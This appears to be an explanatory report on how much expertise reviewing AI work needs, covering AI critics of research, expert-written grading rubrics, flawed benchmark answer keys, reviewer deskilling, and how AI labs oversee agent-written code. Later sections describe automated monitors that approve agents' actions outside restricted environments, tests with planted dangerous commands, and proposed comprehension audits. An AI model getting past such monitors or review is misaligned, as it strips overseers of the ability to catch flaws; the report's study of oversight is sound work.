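Only 15 depended mainly on knowing the subject, such as whether an election was correctly labelled "free and fair" in a dataset. Many of the others required judgement about what a result means. But the AI also caught serious errors that people missed. In one epidemic model, the students had counted everyone currently infected as a new case, and all four versions of the AI caught this.

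Detailed instructions changed which problems the AI found but didn't clearly increase its overlap with the human reviewers. In one project, only the version without special instructions found that the students had never rebuilt their model after changing it, which meant the students were probably comparing the old model with itself. An AI did most of the matching between reviews, and the researchers judged 7% of the matches they checked to be wrong.

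Missing knowledge also causes false alarms. The weakness that Kim and colleagues' scientists mentioned most often was ignorance of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist reviewing this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps them internal and doesn't expect authors to share them. Someone who didn't know this would probably have found the criticism convincing.

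An organisation that uses AI critics therefore still needs people who know which criticisms to act on, and judging those criticisms takes time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent an average of more than four hours assessing the human and AI reviews of each paper.

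## What expertise do AI companies pay for when they buy human judgements?

AI companies increasingly pay specialists to set tasks and write down what a good result looks like, so that an AI can do much of the grading. Specialists can earn many times what companies used to pay for simple labelling. But high pay is weak evidence that checking AI now takes more expertise, because pay can rise for several other reasons.

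### From labelling pictures to rebuilding a workplace

Annotators, most of them contractors, supply the human judgements that AI companies use to train and test models. In the simplest jobs they label data, such as which photos show a bicycle. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare two answers and pick the better one. They also write example answers for an AI to imitate, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring work. Some grade the finished work of agents.

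Much of the early work paid very little. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some data workers in the United States are still badly paid too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes their low wages and unpaid training.

Companies have since moved towards specialists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would increase its number of specialist annotators tenfold, according to Business Insider.

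The work has changed as well. Coding agents could learn from the huge public record of code on GitHub, and tests often show whether a change works. Most professions have no such record. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the example of a petroleum engineer, who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Textbooks don't show how she does it. Handshake, which began by helping students find their first jobs, therefore hires professionals to recreate their working environments, with the files and software they use, and to design tasks for agents to do there and criteria for checking the results.

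### What the work pays

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. That is far above the usual rate. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a commercial job board, listed 4,968 open roles on December 5, at a median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

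Even generalist roles can require a good deal of education. In its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor, one of the largest recruiters of annotators, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants have an interview with an AI system, and must be taking or have just finished a master's degree, or have a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience.

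Companies' total spending on experts has also grown. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the six months. If the contractors averaged between $50 and $90 an hour, they worked between 4.5 and 8 million hours, equivalent to 4,500 to 8,000 people working full-time for six months.

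Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, says its AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in a little over a year, and that 60% to 70% of that revenue goes to experts.

### One expert hour, many answers

The companies can afford these rates partly because they can reuse an expert's judgement many times. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test for tax agents with 50 simulated jobs and 1,789 files. Surge sells this kind of data, so the test is also an advertisement, but it contains a good example of what an expert adds.

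A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of the gain, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would do, but didn't warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A reviewer who checked every statement in the answer would have found nothing wrong. A tax specialist would be more likely to notice that the deadline was missing, because specialists know that it matters and that sales fall through.

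She can put that knowledge into a rubric, for example by awarding points to any answer that mentions the deadline. If she spends two hours on the rubric at $100 an hour and an AI uses it to grade 10,000 answers, her judgement costs two cents per answer. Grading them all herself, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours and cost $250,000. The AI grader only has to recognise whether an answer mentions the deadline, so it doesn't need to know enough tax law to think of the deadline itself.

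OpenAI used this method on a large scale in HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models answer questions about health. It hired 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries points, negative for things an answer shouldn't do. If a physician gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and takes off 5 for suggesting a specific drug, an answer that does both scores 5 out of 10. GPT-4.1 was used to judge which criteria each answer met, and its judgements agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' judgements agreed with one another.

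OpenAI also asked physicians to improve on models' answers. They improved on answers from 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models, at least as measured by the rubrics. So physicians who could no longer write a better answer could still supply criteria for judging one. This somewhat supports the view that checking takes less skill than doing, although the physicians who wrote the rubrics had much more time to think about a conversation than a doctor has in a clinic.

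For GDPval (2025), OpenAI had experienced people from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work. Others from the same occupation did the grading by comparing an AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. A comparison took only a little over an hour, but OpenAI still wanted someone from the occupation to make it.

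These graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so one professional's verdict on one piece of work is not very reliable. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. At first, the best model matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anyone who wants professionals to judge a new model this way must pay them again, whereas a rubric costs almost nothing to reuse.

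### When the expert's answer key is wrong

The AI also repeats the expert's mistakes. If the tax specialist wrote the wrong deadline into her rubric, the AI would penalise the right answer 10,000 times, and a model trained on those grades might learn the mistake.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how wrong answers can accumulate in an answer key. To collect the questions, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors offered $500,000 in prizes and generally kept only those that leading models failed to answer (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

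But a question can defeat a model either because it is hard or because its key is wrong. Suppose a share w of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and the model correctly answers a share a of the others. If it never happens to match a wrong key, the share of the remaining questions with a wrong key is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The table shows the result when 5% of submitted keys are wrong.

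| Sound questions the model answers correctly | Remaining questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 98% | 72% |

As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent failures are actually mistakes in the questions or their answer keys. Experts therefore need to check the questions carefully after the filter. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to confirm that the answer was accurate.

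FutureHouse, a company that builds AI for scientific research, found published evidence against about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. People have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and chemists predict that it would be a solid rather than a gas. Scale AI then checked questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

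The physics questions seem to be worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed in four tests.

| Test | Apparent failures | Question or key at fault | Automatic grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
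| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

One question was how long an electron took to reach a detector, but it included neither a distance nor a speed. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds, and the model lost the point for answering that the time could not be determined. In another case, a grader rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is equal to it.

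The physicists were PhD students, and they saw an AI-written review of each case before deciding, which may have swayed them. When two of them examined the same case, they chose the same category only 71% of the time, but most of their disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the model had made the mistake.

Careful specialists also make mistakes that a model's answers can reveal. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially thought several of its correct answers were wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own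 solutions.

Here the experts mainly settled a disagreement, which probably took less time than the original calculation but didn't take less knowledge. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the expert and the model share, because the model's answer then matches the key.

The models' mistakes became harder to spot as the models improved. Two weaker models applied formulas for five-dimensional space to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors, such as taking its starting values from a relevant published paper when the question specified different ones.

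### Why pay is hard to interpret

Average pay can rise without any change in what experts do, so a rate of $400 an hour doesn't by itself show that checking AI now takes a great deal of expertise. Suppose a company buys 900 hours of simple labelling at $15 an hour and 100 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. It pays an average of $23.50 an hour. If AI takes over 800 hours of the labelling, the average rises to $57.50, although the company buys as much expert time as before and spends about half as much in total.

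Pay also depends on what people can earn elsewhere. A lawyer with paying clients won't work for $50 an hour, however easy the task. But bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. They may accept much less than their skills would normally earn, which could help explain why pay varies so much within one field. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median rate advertised to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category covers many jobs, so the two companies may not pay such different rates for the same one.

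Many of these jobs also combine creating tasks with checking work, so it is hard to tell which of the two companies are paying for. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offers $80 to $90 an hour at Mercor to a specialist in mineral exploration who will both design and review tests for AI models. The clearest evidence of demand for checking is AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, a job that consists of judging whether coding agents' changes are correct and grading failures such as weak tests. It pays about as much as the geophysics job, but one listing can't show that checking has become harder.

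The distinction may matter less than it seems, because someone who writes a task and its rubric is doing part of the checking in advance, much like someone who writes tests for a program. Hourly rates can't show how much expertise this work takes, but a company could find out by having lower-paid and higher-paid annotators write rubrics for the same tasks, then testing which rubrics catch more planted errors.

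Total spending is better evidence that companies want more expert time. Mercor's revenue grew so much that its contractors' total pay must have risen substantially, even if their share of revenue fell. Unless hourly rates jumped, Mercor must have bought more hours. But it may have taken some of that business from rival suppliers, and the figures exclude experts AI companies employ directly.

The growth may not last. Once experts have taught a model a skill, they may not have to teach it again. Handshake is developing an automated grader to reduce its need for people, and in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where an AI can learn with less human feedback. Lord expects demand to continue because each new generation of models needs harder tasks, but he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, companies might need fewer hours of grading and more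 hours from the few people who can still write tasks that the best model fails. Even those people would mostly supply domain expertise, not context knowledge of the company where an agent will work.

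## Do people who mostly review keep the expertise that reviewing needs?

People who mostly review AI work may lose some expertise, but there is little good evidence on how much, or on whether they lose the part that reviewing needs. There is stronger evidence that beginners learn less when they leave the work to AI. So the bigger risk may be that too few people become good reviewers in the first place.

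### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But the skills needed to take over fade when people don't use them. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a plant behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing what happens. People also have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

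She also suspected that the operators of her day still relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

The argument assumes that people still have to handle what the machine can't, and that this takes the same skills as doing the work by hand. The second assumption holds only partly for agents. If the engineer at the online shop finds a wrong refund, she can send the change back and doesn't have to fix it herself within seconds. She may not need to write code as fast as she once did, but she still has to know how refunds work to notice the mistake.

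The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies a similar argument to AI and proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. That test may be too strict. The physicians OpenAI hired for HealthBench could no longer improve on the newest models' answers, but physicians could still write criteria for judging those answers.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

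The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

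The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as we would expect if their earlier figures were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change.

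The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than without it a few months earlier, even though AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. So either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if detection really fell, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers think experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in three months. They suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when the AI is off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors who use AI may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other things, such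 as checking the whole surface of the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, reassuring.

### Engineers who worry about their own skills

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One participant estimated that more than 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much.

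Several engineers described losing knowledge they used to pick up by accident. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses the reading that gives people the context to notice, when reviewing a change, that it conflicts with something elsewhere.

The survey recorded worries and didn't test anyone's skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents weren't worried. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could regain them if needed.

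### Skills that people can afford to lose

Other engineers in the survey compared the change to earlier ones in programming. Early programmers wrote assembly language, which lists each small step for the processor. Most now write in languages that a program called a compiler translates into those steps, and few of them could do the translation themselves. One engineer pointed out that this shift had a downside, because most programmers no longer understand in depth how a computer handles memory.

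Programmers could give up assembly language because they rarely have to check what the compiler produces. A compiler translates code by fixed rules, which don't settle questions such as whether to refund a delivery charge. An agent that gets a request in ordinary English has to make many such decisions. As long as someone has to review those decisions in the code, programmers can't give up reading code the way they gave up assembly language.

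Reviewers can more safely forget the exact spelling of commands. An engineer who has forgotten it can still see that a refund is too high. Her reviewing would suffer more if she forgot how to work out why a program fails, or what a sound design looks like.

### What beginners learn when AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete two short tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. After half an hour of work, the engineers took a quiz on what they had just used. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

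The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, a skill that reviewers need. Anthropic, where the study was done, suggests that the group without AI learned this by making and fixing more mistakes.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
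| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find bugs or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The two people in the first row did something close to careful review, so reviewing may teach beginners a lot if they insist on understanding what they approve. But two people are very weak evidence, and everyone chose their own approach, so the best learners may just have been more curious. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

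Other experiments suggest that the design of the help matters too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues in which ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school students' maths practice marks by 48% but lowered their marks by 17% on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

Using AI can also make people better at working without it. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it. Just seeing an AI-written cover letter helped as much as practising with the AI, perhaps because people learn from good examples. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who had used AI to write a memo pulling together the law on a subject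 were later better at applying that law without AI, according to the abstract quoted by the blog Centennial Man (2026). When everyone then used AI to revise their work, weak memos improved but strong ones got worse.

A longer trial suggests that people who already know a subject get more lasting benefit from using AI. Autor (2025) registered the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to test a tool that helps lawyers draft and critique patent claims. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers took part for three months. On a later task without AI, those who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better on average than the others, and the gain among senior lawyers was 0.45. Junior lawyers didn't gain on average, but more of them did either well or badly. According to Yao, the researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

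### Who will train the next reviewers?

Someone whose first job is to review agents' work may never get the practice that today's reviewers had. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that experienced lawyers notice when an AI-written memo leaves out an important case because they once made that mistake and someone corrected them. A junior who has only reviewed lacks that experience. The argument is plausible, but the experiments above lasted three months at most, so they can't show what years of reviewing would teach.

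Juniors may also learn less from colleagues. In the Microsoft researchers' survey, half of respondents said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

Companies are also hiring fewer juniors for work that AI can do. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll data to track employment among people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. That left employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The economists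 don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before most people used AI.

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that, in the year after ChatGPT's release, software job adverts requiring three years' experience or less fell by 14% to 15% relative to those requiring more. Employers also began asking for more experience for jobs with the same titles. The fall began almost immediately, before many companies could have reorganised their work, so it may partly reflect employers' expectations of AI, or other changes in the industry.

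A company that trains too few people might not notice for years. Suppose it needs 100 experienced reviewers, loses ten a year and takes seven years to train each replacement. If it stops hiring juniors, the people already in training will fill the gaps for seven years. After that it will lose ten reviewers a year, and even if it starts hiring again at that point, the new juniors won't be ready for another seven years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work are much better at showing how people use the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones. If agents need far fewer expert reviewers by the time the shortage begins, the company will have lost little, but it has to decide whether to keep hiring juniors before it knows how many reviewers it will need.

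### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum article recommends that organisations require such practice, as airlines require pilots to practise flying without autopilot. Some engineers at Anthropic already do it by choice, occasionally solving a problem themselves that they know Claude could solve.

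The Polish study gives this idea less support than one might expect. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without it. That is far more unaided practice than most companies would pay for, but their detection rate fell. If the fall reflected a real loss of skill, practice alone didn't prevent it. If it came from a change in patients, the study doesn't show that the doctors needed more practice.

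Practice also takes time, and people may resist it. An engineer who codes by hand for half a day a week spends a tenth of her working time doing so. When METR tried to repeat an experiment comparing developers' work with and without AI, 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, according to an article published by O'Reilly. The article recommends having people write the tests for AI-written code, which would make them think through what the code should do. At the online shop, an engineer who had to write a test for partial returns would have to find out what happens to the delivery charge.

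Tests without AI can at least show who has learned. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly less. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear link between these signs and improvement. Yao suggests that people who used AI to support their practice got through the qualifying rounds, while those who used it to replace practice did not. He couldn't see who used AI, so this is a guess.

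### Planted errors

Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A company that plants errors in a review queue can avoid some of this distrust by telling reviewers right after each verdict which errors it planted, so that they have no reason to blame the agent for them.

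Planted errors have kept people alert to rare targets in some image experiments, but staying alert isn't the same as keeping up knowledge. An engineer who misses a planted refund error because she has forgotten the delivery policy will learn from it only if someone explains what she missed. Bainbridge argues that because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, simulator training has to teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses to particular faults.

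Planted errors may be more useful for finding out whether reviewers are losing skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. Every six months, a software company could give its reviewers a few code changes with known errors, some to review with an AI reviewer's help and some without. If the errors stayed equally difficult, a falling catch rate without AI would show that reviewers were losing skill, even if the AI's help kept overall results steady.

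## How should an AI lab staff its oversight?

An AI lab should probably have specialists read the changes that could do the most harm, let AI or generalists sort the rest, and keep measuring what the sorting misses. The labs' own reports describe parts of such a system but give few figures on how well it works.

A lab has more at stake than an online shop, because its agents help write the code that trains and monitors the next agents. An unnoticed flaw can end up in a new model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that removing the flaw then means retraining the model, if anyone discovers it.

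### Who reviews the work now

At Anthropic, AI reviews every code change and people review some of them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and human review had become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes its response in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Several agents read each proposed change, each looking for one kind of problem. People must still approve changes to the most critical code. For the rest, they check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.

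New AI reviewers start on probation, when a person has to approve their comments, and security staff test them with harmful changes. Anthropic also examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which the checks in use at the time had missed, and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them.

Clinton doesn't give the size of the human sample or how often people overturn an automated approval, both of which outsiders would need to judge the system. His claim that the specialised agents don't share blind spots is doubtful if they all run on Claude, since even models from different families tend to make the same mistakes.

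OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much work the company's agents do, but not who reviews their code. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Bodkin and colleagues quote one OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and another who says staff have to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's output. They also note that Google's chief executive has said AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it, which leaves open how closely the engineers read it.

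Automated checks are also replacing people who approved an agent's actions one at a time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its restricted environment. Anthropic has a similar system, and two of its staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system caught 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted among routine requests, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Engineers working on their own systems might be more careful than paid testers, but a lab would get little protection from hiring people to approve each action.

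Software also does most of the monitoring for bad behaviour. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers automatic monitoring of pull requests and of staff use of Claude Code. One of the company's own models reviewed the August edition, with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust which helps govern Anthropic can ask for an outside review but had not done so. An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than an outside expert, but it may share the blind spots of the models it assesses.

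METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of its internal agents' actions, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring and raised its safety standards.

### Review in public AI projects

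The labs publish so little about human review that Bodkin and colleagues turned to public code. They analysed pull requests in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700.

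People reviewed roughly 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. But that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so it may come from a few very busy projects.

Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or more than three a day. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by spring 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers picked these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI, so the figures don't show that heavy users of agents escape review. In projects that were active throughout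 the study, the typical review rate for such accounts was higher, at about 40%.

Reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed in early 2024. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 on changes with signs of AI use and 1.8 on the others. Some of the others probably contained AI-written code too, because many tools leave no trace. The decline could mean that reviewers pay less attention, or that the code is longer or has fewer faults. These projects are public, and the labs' private code may get a different amount of review.

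### Testing whether people understand what they approve

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised it and approved the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it, and no leading lab publishes any measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

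They propose that labs test this with "comprehension audits", which are similar to a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors choose and study a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for about 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find things in the code but not to work out answers. For every important question about the design, the code's behaviour or how the work was done, at least one person must know the answer. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly. A team that fails must show that it understands the work before the lab can release anything that depends on it.

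The paper includes an invented example, drafted with Claude, in which a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks him what happens if a test stops early, he says the software leaves that version out. It actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other versions' scores, so a version that never finished its tests could rank first. The team fails the audit, although someone had reviewed every pull request.

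In a second example, a team dismisses an odd result without good reason but passes the audit because it can explain what it did. The audits test understanding, and people who understand their work can still be wrong about it. A lab would therefore need both the audits and ordinary review.

If a share q of a lab's projects would fail, then n randomly chosen audits will find at least one failure with probability

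1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is only 58%, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as a team whose output triples while its reviewers leave fewer and fewer comments.

Nobody has tried the audits at a leading lab. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. The auditors would need to be as qualified as subject specialists, so the audits would add to a lab's need for experts. If the auditors found few gaps, the lab couldn't be sure whether its staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. It could find out by putting the same questions to engineers who hadn't worked on the project, since they would pass only if the questions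 were too easy.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act also requires organisations that use AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers have to understand.

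These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before then. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. Forkast gives these dates, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the months.

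An agent that writes a lab's training code generally isn't on the high-risk list. A lab that used AI to screen job applicants would need a competent overseer for that system, but that rule wouldn't apply to the agents building its next model.

### A thousand changes a week

How a lab should divide work between specialists and cheaper reviewers depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. In an invented example, a lab's agents submit 1,000 changes a week, 20 of which are seriously flawed. A specialist takes an hour to read a change, catches 90% of the flawed ones and never rejects sound work. If specialists read every change, they catch 18 of the 20 flawed ones in 1,000 hours.

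The lab could instead have generalists spend ten minutes on each change and pass on anything suspicious. If they flag 60% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones, specialists read only 110 changes and catch 10.8 flaws. The two groups together spend about 277 hours. Better specialists would hardly help, because the generalists miss eight flaws and even perfect specialists could catch only the other 12.

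Specialists could also check a random sample of the changes that the generalists passed. If the first reader catches a share c₁ of flaws, specialists catch a share c₂ of the flaws they see, and the sample covers a share s of the unflagged changes, then the share of all flaws caught is

c₂ × (c₁ + s(1 − c₁))

A 10% sample takes 89 hours and adds about 0.7 flaws. To compare the arrangements, suppose every hour of staff time costs the same and each missed flaw takes a certain number of hours to fix.

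| Arrangement | Hours a week | Flaws caught (of 20) | Cheapest if a missed flaw costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | Under 26 hours |
| Generalists first, then specialists | 277 | 10.8 | 26 to 100 hours |
| The same, plus a 10% random check | 366 | 11.5 | Never |
| Specialists read everything | 1,000 | 18 | Over 100 hours |

If each missed flaw loses 50 hours, for example, sending changes to generalists first takes 737 hours in total, including the hours lost to the 9.2 missed flaws. Having specialists read everything takes 1,100. If each missed flaw loses 500 hours, the totals are about 4,900 hours with generalists first and 2,000 with specialists reading everything.

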